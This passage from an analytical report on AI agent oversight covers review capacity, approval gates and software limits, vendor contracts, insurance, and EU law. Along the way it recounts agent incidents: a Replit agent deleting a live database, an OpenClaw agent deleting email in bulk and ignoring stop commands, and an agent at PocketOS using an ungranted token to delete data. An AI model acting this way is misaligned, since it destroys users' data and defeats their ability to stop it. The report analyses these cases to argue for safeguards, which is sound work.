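If these shares cover the same months as the growth in volume, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests. They still fell behind, because the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

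The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best evidence against the worry about review capacity. It suggests that some of the lost human reviews had not been catching much, or that the automated reviews made up for them. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code was to maintain, and they studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. Code is also among the easiest things to restore after an error, so these results don't show that lighter review would be safe for payments.

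### When every step is approved but the result is not

A reviewer who reads every request carefully can still approve a bad result. Huang argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026) that people authorise tasks, agents choose the operations, and harm appears in the outcome. Permission systems usually check operations one at a time, so a record may show dozens of approvals without showing the outcome they produced.

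For example, a shop's manager might ask an agent to sell off slow stock. The agent proposes cutting the price of a $100 lamp by 10%, and the manager approves. The lamp doesn't sell, so the agent proposes another 10% cut a few days later. After seven cuts the lamp costs $47.83, less than the $50 the shop paid for it. Each cut is reasonable given the one before, and the manager approves all seven without ever deciding to sell at a loss.

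Huang applies the argument to the Replit agent that deleted a live database, attributing the loss to many unchallenged steps. The argument fits this case less well than it fits harm that builds up gradually, as with the lamp, because the deletion was a single operation that a gate could have held for review.

One remedy is to have people approve the intended result before the agent starts. Huang cites a Google DeepMind proposal that nobody should delegate a task unless software can check its outcome. This would rule out a lot of useful work, since many business tasks have no such check. A simpler remedy is to limit the running total. A rule that no price may fall below cost would have stopped the seventh cut and left a person with a real decision to make.

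Laws that require human oversight may not settle the matter either. Huang points out that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems without specifying whether people must oversee operations or outcomes.

### The agent that kept deleting email

Huang also describes a Meta researcher, Yue, who gave the agent OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act without her approval. The agent's memory system dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue sent it stop commands from her phone, but it carried on until she ended the program by hand. Huang's account is second-hand and doesn't say how many messages Yue lost.

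Yue noticed the problem as it happened, but her stop commands failed because they were just more text for the agent to process. Her earlier instruction to wait for approval was not enforced by any software either. Ending the program worked because it did not depend on the agent following instructions. A credential that could read email but not delete it would have protected her from the start, because the agent could only have suggested deletions.

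### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026, newspapers reported that Amazon was bringing back human approval after failures on its retail website. The site had four serious incidents in one week, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours.

The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the newspaper's claim that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to add "controlled friction" to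 changes in the most critical parts of the retail business. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, these measures were to last 90 days and cover about 335 systems.

Amazon disputed much of this, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also told Fortune that the meeting was a routine weekly review (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*).

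The two accounts conflict on the sign-off rule, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether Amazon ever adopted it. They conflict less on "controlled friction". Amazon could have added extra checks on every change to a critical system and still be right in its denial, because those checks would not be aimed at engineers who use AI.

A rule that sent only AI-written code to senior engineers would have missed the one incident Amazon connects with AI, because a person acted on the AI's bad advice. A rule based on which system a change affects could have caught it if the reviewer knew the wiki was out of date.

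Senior sign-off would also concentrate the review work on a few people. In April 2026 the average active developer in He and colleagues' study produced about 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Someone who had to approve the work of six such developers would review about 13 pull requests each working day. At 15 minutes each, this would take more than three hours, compared with an hour and a half in early 2025.

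Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, similarly complains that the peer review Amazon made mandatory after the Kiro outage depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, but Roytburg says the people laid off in October were mostly middle managers, so it is unclear how many reviewers the company lost.

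### Approval gates or software limits

Approval gates are useful because a person can notice a problem that no rule covers, such as a refund for a parcel that staff have already replaced. Limits enforced by software work the same way at any hour and after any number of actions, but they need upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

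These controls place the work on different companies.

| Control | Who sets it up | Who does the continuing work | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Agent vendor | Adopting firm's staff, for every request | Harm spread over many steps, and whatever a tired reviewer approves |
| Approval of a plan | Agent vendor | Adopting firm's staff, once per task | Departures from the plan |
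| A credential with narrow scope | Platform provider offers it and the adopting firm chooses it | Adopting firm, when the agent's job changes | Wrong uses of a permitted action |
| A limit on totals, such as a price floor | Adopting firm, or a vendor or platform that offers the setting | Adopting firm, when its business changes | Errors nobody predicted |

An approval gate costs the vendor little because the vendor builds it once, but the adopting firm pays reviewers for as long as the agent runs, and pays more as more actions need approval. Software limits take more work to set up, some of it by the platform provider, but they cost barely more to run when the agent takes ten times as many actions. If the vendor reviews actions automatically, it takes back some of the routine checking, though the firm still has to handle whatever the automatic reviewer cannot judge.

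A firm buying an agent should ask how many approval requests an hour the product will generate, and compare that with how many its staff can review. Limits can handle whatever the firm can state as a rule, which leaves people to review the payments, messages and deletions that need judgement. If a small shop can spare one employee for an hour a day, she can check about 20 actions at three minutes each. If the agent regularly sends her more than that, the shop can give the agent less to do or pay for more of her time.

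## Who bears the loss under contracts and insurance

A shop pays an employee to check its AI agent's refunds because wrong refunds cost the shop money. The agent's vendor has the same reason to build a control only if it also loses money on the errors that control would prevent. The contract between them therefore influences who builds the controls, as well as who pays after an error.

Vendors are influenced by the wish to keep their customers and reputations, as well as by their contracts. A week after the PocketOS incident, Railway announced a delay for deletions made through its API, even though its enterprise terms make customers responsible for backups.

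### What the vendors' terms require of customers

Published terms mostly place the duty to check an agent's work on the customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using them. Outputs are the model's responses, which for an agent would presumably include its tool calls. The terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

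OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, include a clause on "dots", OpenAI's name for some of its agents, and related features. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give these agents, and is responsible for the actions they take on its behalf. The customer must also provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, including setting limits and reviewing the agents' actions and messages. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer must raise the error with its bank or payment company. ConductAtlas records this clause as new on 30 September 2026.

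The OpenAI clause writes into a contract something close to the view that adopting firms should own oversight. It doesn't specify how much review is enough. A retailer whose agents take 1,000 actions an hour could reasonably say that reviewing 20 of them was "appropriate to the task", and OpenAI could disagree after something went wrong.

Cursor, made by Anysphere, has a feature that runs the agent's code without a person's confirmation. A customer that turns it on assumes all the risks, expressly including data loss, and must supply "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring" itself. The same clause appears in Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, for businesses that have one in place, and in its *Terms of Service*, which cover everyone else.

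The master agreement is undated. It lists SpaceXAI as an affiliate, which suggests the text is recent, so the version in force in April 2026 may have differed. ConductAtlas dates the current standard terms to 3 September 2026, but some of their wording is older. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, traces the statement that users bear all the risks of the AI's suggestions to 19 June 2025, ten months before the PocketOS deletion.

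### Warranties, caps and indemnities

A warranty is a promise about the product's quality, and a liability cap is the most a company will pay if it breaks its promises. An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party.

| Terms | Promise about quality | Usual cap on what the vendor pays | Outsiders' claims the vendor covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms | None | Fees for the previous 12 months | Intellectual property |
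| OpenAI, services agreement of 1 May 2025 | Service matches its documentation | Payments for the previous 12 months | Intellectual property |
| Anysphere, master agreement | Service substantially matches its documentation | Payments for the previous 12 months | Intellectual property |
| Anysphere, standard terms | None | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | None |

OpenAI has since replaced the agreement in the table. ConductAtlas (2026) shows a version dated 1 December 2025, so the details may have changed.

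OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Anysphere's master agreement both remove their liability caps for deliberate misconduct and gross negligence, meaning carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and excludes only indemnities. For products in beta or preview, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set a lower cap of $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Claude Code's automatic reviewer started as a research preview, so the lower cap presumably applied to businesses that relied on it then.

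The terms exclude some kinds of loss entirely, before any cap applies. Anthropic excludes indirect losses and lists lost data and lost profits among them. Anysphere's master agreement excludes loss of data, revenue and profits "whether direct or indirect", with no exception for gross negligence. If a customer proved that Anysphere had been grossly negligent, the cap would not apply, but the customer still couldn't claim for lost data.

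Vendors' indemnities give customers little protection against an agent's mistakes. A vendor may defend a customer in court if an agent copies somebody's protected code into the customer's product, but if the agent deletes the records of the customer's clients, the customer has to handle those clients' claims itself.

Vendors could model cover for agent errors on their intellectual property indemnities. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity from customers who disabled or didn't use the relevant safety features, and Anysphere has a similar condition. A vendor could likewise pay for wrong deletions that its reviewer let through, as long as the customer had not switched the reviewer off. The vendor would then have a financial reason to improve the reviewer, but also to make it block more actions.

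### The platform provider's terms

Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, updated on 29 January 2026, makes the customer liable for every use of the service that results from access Railway gave it. This wording is broad enough to cover use by an agent that finds a token in a file. Under the agreement, the customer must also back up what it stores, and Railway isn't meant to hold the only copy.

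Railway promises "commercially reasonable" safeguards against accidental or unauthorised access, use, alteration or disclosure of customers' data. The promise doesn't mention deletion, though a lawyer might argue that deleting data alters it. If Railway falls short, the customer can report the failure, and Railway then has 30 days to correct it or produce a plan. If it does neither acceptably, the customer's only remedy is to end the agreement.

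In the equivalent promise in its customer agreement, AWS agrees to take reasonable measures to help customers secure their content against accidental or unlawful "loss", access or disclosure. This wording is more helpful to a customer that has lost data, though customers also have their own security duties.

Railway's advice to customers matches its contract. Its documentation page *Use Cases* states that Railway's databases come without a service-level agreement (a promise about availability) unless the customer arranges one with the sales team. The page advises customers with production databases to configure backups and practice restoring them.

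### What a firm in PocketOS's position could recover

PocketOS got its data back, so its remaining losses would have been staff time, lost business and anything it paid to the rental companies that use its software. Neither side has published a total. Suppose a similar firm lost $60,000 and paid for ten Cursor users at $40 a month each.

Under Anysphere's standard terms, the firm could recover at most six months' payments, or $2,400, which is 4% of its loss. It would probably get less, because the terms exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the firm had let the agent run code without confirmation, Anysphere could argue that the firm had accepted the whole risk and was owed nothing.

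The master agreement gives the firm a somewhat better case. If Cursor's guardrails didn't work as documented, as Crane complained, Anysphere may have broken its promise that the service would substantially match the documentation. But the cap would be $4,800, which is less than the firm could easily spend on a lawyer, and the exclusions for data, revenue and profits would still apply.

A claim against Anthropic would face an earlier obstacle, because PocketOS used the model through Cursor and so probably had a contract for this work only with Anysphere. Anysphere's master agreement also disclaims warranties on behalf of its "Key Technology Providers", which include the suppliers of its AI models.

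A small firm may be on Railway's standard terms rather than its enterprise agreement. According to Railway's own summary, its *Terms of Service* limit its warranties and cap damages, but the summary gives no amounts. Under the enterprise agreement, the firm would have to explain why it had no backup of its own. The most valuable thing PocketOS received was the restored data, which Railway might not have owed it under terms like these.

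The loss can also move further along the chain. If a firm like PocketOS caps its own liability in the same way, the car rental businesses that spent a Saturday without their bookings would absorb much of the cost. They didn't choose the agent, the model or the cloud host, and had no way to limit what the agent could do. (Statutes restrict some of these clauses, so a court might not enforce every cap and exclusion as written.)

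### Clifford Chance's analysis

These terms fit a pattern described in *Agentic AI*, a briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance dated 9 February 2026. It finds that under many technology agreements the customer bears the risk of what an agent does, even if the customer configured it correctly. Standard contracts exclude the losses that a faulty agent is most likely to cause, and the briefing gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such losses can far exceed the liability cap, which is based on subscription fees.

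The briefing finds that contracts treat legal compliance in a contradictory way. The supplier largely controls whether the agent stays within the permissions the customer has set, but the customer bears the consequences if the agent breaks the law, for example in rejecting job applicants or misusing personal data. The customer may have to explain the agent's decision to a regulator without any right to the records needed to do so.

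This criticism is fair, but permissions and behaviour were harder to separate at PocketOS than it implies. The agent there used a token that nobody had given it, so Cursor and PocketOS could each say, with some justification, that the other controlled the part that failed.

Clifford Chance concedes that customers who pay a large sum or buy a custom system may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap or wider indemnities, while buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not. A fairer split of liability may also raise the price. Clifford Chance expects suppliers to offer better terms as agents spread, as they did when software moved online. Where the contract protects customers too little, it advises them to keep agents away from irreversible actions and to require human review of important ones. Clifford Chance earns fees from negotiating contracts, which probably makes its advice to limit the agent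 instead more credible.

### Clauses that lawyers propose

Other law firms have suggested terms that would give customers more control over agents, as well as more money after a failure.

- **Scope.** Bristows' *Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement* suggests defining which kinds of action are within the agent's intended scope. This gives both sides a clearer test of whether the agent has failed, and something to attach liability to.
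- **Authority.** Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* wants the contract to cover how a customer gives an agent authority to place orders or send messages, how it withdraws that authority, and what the vendor owes if the agent goes beyond it.
- **Records.** Buddle Findlay would require enough logging to review the agent's actions afterwards. The Australian firm Lander & Rogers adds that suppliers should have to keep the logs for a set period.
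- **Review.** Bristows would specify what triggers human review, where the approval gates are, and what happens if they fail.
- **Suspension.** Bristows also proposes a right to disable the agent quickly, with a stated deadline and a duty on the supplier to help during the incident.
- **Earlier versions.** Charles Russell Speechlys raises the possibility of making the supplier keep older versions of the system, and warns that suppliers will try to pass on the cost.

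Access to records may be the most useful of these for a small firm, because it needs the records to repair an error even when the liability cap makes a legal claim pointless. A right to suspend helps with errors that build up over hours, such as a run of wrong refunds, but not with a deletion that takes seconds. A firm can often stop the agent without this right by revoking the agent's credential.

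Returning to an older version of an agent doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so a customer could go back to last month's version and still have this month's wrong refunds. A duty to reverse an action would have to name the action and the company that can reverse it. For example, it could require a cloud host to keep deleted storage for 48 hours and restore it on request. A duty to give notice should require a vendor that finds a fault affecting many customers to tell them within a fixed time, because each customer may otherwise see only one odd refund.

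Even under a generous contract, someone has to establish what caused an error. Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI* asks what redress a business has when an AI customer service agent mishandles refunds, replacements or account details. For a particular refund, the answer depends on whether the agent misread its instruction or the business gave a bad one.

### Who can take a precaution most cheaply

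Economists and lawyers use a test for who should bear a loss, which the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In its simplest version, the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents.

Suppose an agent vendor has 10,000 customers and can add a confirmation step before deletions for $2 million, or $200 per customer. If every customer built its own step for $20,000, together they would spend $200 million, 100 times as much. Even if only some customers needed the step, the vendor could build it for less than they could as long as there were more than 100 of them.

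Now suppose each customer has a 2% chance a year of losing $25,000 to a deletion that the step would prevent. Each customer's expected loss is $500 a year, too little to justify spending $20,000. Expected losses across all customers total $5 million a year, so the vendor's $2 million would be well spent. But if the contract leaves those losses with the customers, building the step doesn't save the vendor that $5 million. The vendor and its customers may therefore all decide not to build it, even though they would be better off as a group if the vendor did.

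The vendor might still build the protection if customers would pay for it. Each customer should be willing to pay up to $500 a year for protection that costs $200 once. This argument, associated with the economist Ronald Coase, implies that the original contract hardly matters when the parties can bargain easily. But customers who click to accept standard terms rarely bargain, and few could estimate their chance of a wrong deletion as well as the vendor.

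The calculation also has to include the time customers spend answering confirmations. If each customer spends half an hour a month at $30 an hour, that adds $180 a year per customer, or $1.8 million in total. The confirmation step is still worth having, but customers would bear nearly half of the first year's cost.

Some controls cost less when the customer builds them, such as limiting an agent's credentials to what it needs. The customer's engineer knows what the agent is for and which systems it should reach, and might finish in four hours at $100 an hour. The vendor would first have to learn the customer's systems, which might take 30 hours at the same rate, and then start again for the next customer, whose systems are different.

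| Control | Cost per customer if the vendor does it | Cost per customer if the customer does it | Cheaper party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before deletions | $200 | $20,000 | Vendor |
| Limits on one firm's credentials | $3,000 | $400 | Customer |

The second row assumes that the platform provider already offers narrow enough scopes. The provider itself could add a delay on deletions at a lower cost than any other party.

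These examples are evidence against both a contract that leaves all losses with the customer and one that makes the vendor pay for every error. If the vendor always paid, a firm would have less reason to spend $400 on its credentials, and careful customers would pay higher prices to cover the losses of careless ones. A better contract would make each side pay for failures of the controls it could supply more cheaply than the other. The vendor would cover deletions that its confirmation step should have held, and the customer would cover losses that a narrower credential would have prevented.

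Such a contract is harder to apply than to write. The PocketOS deletion, for example, would fall under both headings and also involve Railway. Each company would also have a reason to exaggerate the cost of its own precautions. A fixed split agreed in advance, such as half each up to $50,000, would be cruder but would avoid much of the argument.

### How insurers treat agents' errors

A firm that can't recover a loss from its vendor may try to insure against it. Whether an older policy pays can depend on wording that wasn't written with agents in mind. For example, a cyber policy that covers break-ins might not cover data deleted by an agent the firm installed. A professional liability policy might cover claims from the firm's clients but not the firm's own losses.

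Some insurers have excluded AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. These policies mainly cover injury, damage to physical property and claims such as libel. They commonly leave out lost data, so the exclusions would probably change little for a firm like PocketOS. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader AI exclusion in 2025 for policies covering company directors and professional services. That exclusion could matter more, because a software firm may rely on professional services cover when its clients lose money.

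Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for losses caused when an AI system performs worse than expected. If an agent has always issued one wrong refund in a thousand, such a policy may not cover the next one, because the insurer may have expected that error rate.

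The start-up AIUC ties insurance to controls through its standard, AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. Its requirements include restricting unsafe tool calls, keeping logs and planning for failures. Outside testers check the agent repeatedly. The standard is mainly aimed at companies that sell agents, so a certificate would be some evidence about the product a shop buys, but not about the credentials the shop then gives it. AIUC also stands to gain if its standard becomes a normal condition of doing business.

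After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers refused to cover firms that had not turned on multi-factor login, and firms that had put it off for years adopted it. Insurers could similarly ask firms about their agents, for example whether an agent can reach the backups and when the firm last restored a backup.

Insurers could also charge less when a firm gives good answers about its safeguards. If a firm has a 2% chance a year of a deletion that costs $100,000, the insurer's break-even premium is $2,000 a year. If a tested backup cuts the cost of each deletion to $10,000, that premium falls to $200. The firm already had a reason to test its backups, because it would bear the loss, but a discount of up to $1,800 a year would give it a figure to compare with the cost of testing.

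## What the law assigns

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. A job applicant whom an AI agent wrongly rejects has no contract with the agent's vendor, so she never agreed to the vendor's liability cap. Legislators and courts can give companies duties towards people like her. Some laws require controls before anything goes wrong, and others determine who pays afterwards.

### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

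The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides most of its duties between "providers" and "deployers". Under the Act's definitions, as reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The agent vendor is therefore usually the provider and the adopting firm the deployer, but a firm that builds an agent for its own use is both.

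Railway, whose servers carried out the deletion at PocketOS, would probably have been neither, because it did not supply or use the agent. The Act's main division of duties thus has the same gap as CoSAI's framework.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the Act treats general-purpose models and AI systems as different legal categories, so companies that train the underlying models have separate duties. For example, they must give companies that build on their models the information needed to comply. The heaviest duties apply to the most capable models and concern large-scale dangers such as weapons and loss of human control. A wrong refund would not normally involve these dangers.

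### How the duties divide for high-risk systems

Most of the Act's oversight requirements apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for listed uses in eight sensitive areas, such as employment and education, and some systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A retailer's agent that screens job applications would normally be high-risk. Four of the Act's articles divide the work on such an agent roughly as follows.

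| Task | Provider (the agent vendor) | Deployer (the retailer) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Builds measures into the agent, or identifies measures for the retailer to apply | Assigns trained people with the authority to act |
| Logs | Makes the agent able to record events automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses data on the agent's performance throughout its life | Watches the agent in use, reports risks and suspends use if necessary |

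Under Article 14, the vendor can build in an oversight measure, leave one for the retailer to apply, or both. For example, the agent could hold every rejection until a recruiter approves it, or the vendor could instruct the retailer to check a sample each day. Either way, the vendor has to identify the measure before it sells the agent. It must also make the agent understandable enough for the retailer's staff to notice faults, and let them override or reverse the agent's output and stop it "in a safe state".

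Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override. Such a limit resembles a narrow credential more than a written instruction, which the model may ignore. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not create a duty by itself.

Article 14 is less helpful for recovering from errors. A recruiter can reverse a rejection, but the article does not expressly require backups or a way to restore deleted records. Its purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a firm can lose its sales database without endangering any of these.

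The logging rule, Article 12, requires records that help people identify risks and monitor the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough, because many failures come from unclear roles or people not exercising their oversight. At the retailer, a log could show that a recruiter approved 200 rejections but not whether she opened any of the applications.

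The vendor and the retailer share the duty to monitor the agent. Article 72 requires the vendor to gather performance data, some of which may come from deployers. Article 26 requires the retailer to monitor the agent according to the vendor's instructions. If the retailer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed could create a risk covered by the Act, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities. This division makes sense for hiring errors, because the retailer can compare rejected applications with the job requirements, and the vendor can find out whether other customers' agents reject the same kinds of people.

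None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, partly because the technical standards explaining the duties were late. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, which would leave vendors in the eight listed areas three months to use it.

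### Agents the high-risk rules may not reach

Many agents that change software or company data are not high-risk, so these duties may never apply to them. Editing a website, tidying a database and refunding lost parcels are not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, systems outside the regulated categories have no requirements under the Act, and 85% of AI systems are in this position. That estimate dates from the drafting of the law, before most current agents existed.

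Even AI systems used in important infrastructure often fall outside the high-risk category. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include an AI fire alarm controller in a cloud data centre, because it directly protects people and equipment, but exclude AI systems that manage requests to fix technical faults or optimise a network. An agent that deleted a cloud customer's data while resolving such a request could therefore do enormous commercial damage without being classed as high-risk.

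Some rules apply to agents in general. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's definitions of models and systems cover them. Since August 2026, for example, the Act has required transparency about AI systems that talk to people. A customer should therefore be able to tell that an AI agent is handling her missing parcel, but the rule does not help the shop find out whether the agent's refund was correct.

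General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because a firm can use the same product to rename files or rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of an agent's purpose, and the agent as high-risk, if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in one sentence of the terms of service would not be enough if the vendor's advertising promoted them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published this version for consultation.

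The draft could bring some widely sold agents under the high-risk rules even though most of their customers use them for ordinary office work. It also gives vendors a reason to exclude high-risk uses clearly in all their materials. A customer that then puts the agent to an excluded use may take on duties it did not expect.

### When an adopting firm becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a document-summarising agent. If a firm connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, the agent has a new use and may be in a different risk class.

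The firm would then owe the provider's duties, including those on oversight design, logging and monitoring. The original vendor would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would normally have to cooperate by supplying technical documents, explaining known failures and giving the firm access for testing. The vendor would have no such duty if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. The firm could then lack the documents it needs to show that the agent is safe.

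Another part of Article 25 may help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI systems, models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. A small shop without the bargaining power to get a useful agreement would probably do better not to use the agent for job applications.

This arrangement partly follows the view that adopting firms should own oversight, since the firm that chose the new use takes on the main duties. That is fair when a firm ignores a clear warning, but harsher when a manager connects one more data source without knowing that the change has any legal effect.

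### Whether the Act requires too little of deployers

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act does too little to make deployers oversee agents. Providers must design for oversight and specify suitable measures, but Gardhouse et al. read the Act as not requiring deployers to implement those measures. They find this hard to justify because deployers are closest to what the system does. Deployers may also have the most control over an agent in use.

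Article 26 gives deployers more to do than this reading implies. They must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their staff and resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This wording makes little sense if deployers can ignore the measures. Deployers who breach Article 26 also face the same maximum fine as providers who breach their duties, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

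Gardhouse and colleagues accept that deployers must follow instructions, but doubt that this general duty clearly extends to complex oversight mechanisms. This point is stronger, because a retailer's duty depends heavily on what its vendor writes in the instructions. If they require a recruiter to check every rejection, the retailer has a specific task. If they recommend only "appropriate supervision", the retailer can argue that almost any arrangement is enough. The Act requires deployers to implement oversight, but lets the provider decide much of what that involves.

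Deployers also may not have the most control. A deployer chooses the task and issues the credentials, while the vendor controls the agent's defaults and can change them overnight. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the vendor may lack detailed information about the model it builds on, which would make its own oversight duties harder to meet. Adding duties for deployers would not give the vendor that information.

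Some deployers may not know about the duties they already have. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by an adviser who helps firms prepare for the Act, describes a common belief that these duties are "the vendor's job". This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with SoftwareOne's doubts about whether firms are ready for the duties Microsoft assigns them.

A firm that loses money because its vendor breached the Act can complain to a regulator. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives individuals no right to sue, so anyone who wants compensation has to rely on another law.

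### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA launched in January 2026, covers ordinary business agents that the EU's high-risk rules may miss. It recommends assessing and limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping people use agents responsibly. A shop could apply all four recommendations to a refund agent without first determining whether the agent is legally high-risk.

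IMDA holds the deploying organisation accountable and advises it to divide tasks among its managers, product teams, security staff and users, and to define outside suppliers' duties in contracts. A small firm on a vendor's standard terms may be unable to negotiate those contracts.

The framework covers low-risk agents, which is its main advantage over the EU's rules. Its main disadvantage is that it is voluntary, so IMDA cannot fine a firm for ignoring it. After an accident, a court or business partner could still use it as a guide to what a careful firm would have done.

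### The EU's new product liability directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation. It expressly treats software as a product and covers AI systems. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong action by an agent would not automatically make it defective, since nobody can reasonably expect software to be perfect.

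The right to compensation belongs to natural persons (human beings, not companies). Others, such as an heir or an insurer that has already paid, can sometimes bring the claim for them. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for professional purposes. The following losses show where the limits probably fall, assuming a defective agent caused each one.

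| Loss | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a person's family photos | Yes | The data is private |
| An agent deletes a freelance designer's client files, which she also uses privately | No | Any professional use of data excludes it |
| An agent deletes a company's booking database | No | The data is professional and the owner is a company |
| A driver loses a day's pay because of the missing bookings | No | Lost money alone is not enough |
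| A patient suffers an injury because an agent changed a dosage record | Yes | The directive covers personal injury |

PocketOS therefore could not have claimed compensation under the directive for a lost database, even if Cursor's agent had been defective and the new rules had applied. The exclusion covers most of the production data that firms want agents to work on. A firm that loses such data still depends mainly on its contracts, its insurance and national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make some fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

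For the losses it covers, the directive gives claimants several advantages over a customer with a typical software contract. A company cannot use a contract to exclude or cap its liability to the injured person. The injured person can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product, so a model provider might have to pay alongside an agent vendor. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer.

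A manufacturer also can't escape liability just because a defect appeared after the sale if it came from software or updates the manufacturer still controlled. This matters for agents because a vendor can change the model behind a product while customers are using it. When a claimant has a plausible case, courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. Vendors therefore have a legal reason to keep usable traces.

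These rules could help businesses indirectly. If a vendor adds a confirmation step because it might have to pay for consumers' deleted photos, a shop that uses the same agent gets that step too. The effect will be smaller for products that vendors sell only to businesses, since these handle little private data belonging to the user.

### The defence that the AI did it

A firm whose customer is harmed might argue that its AI system acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to an Air Canada web page that said the airline did not give the reduction after travel.

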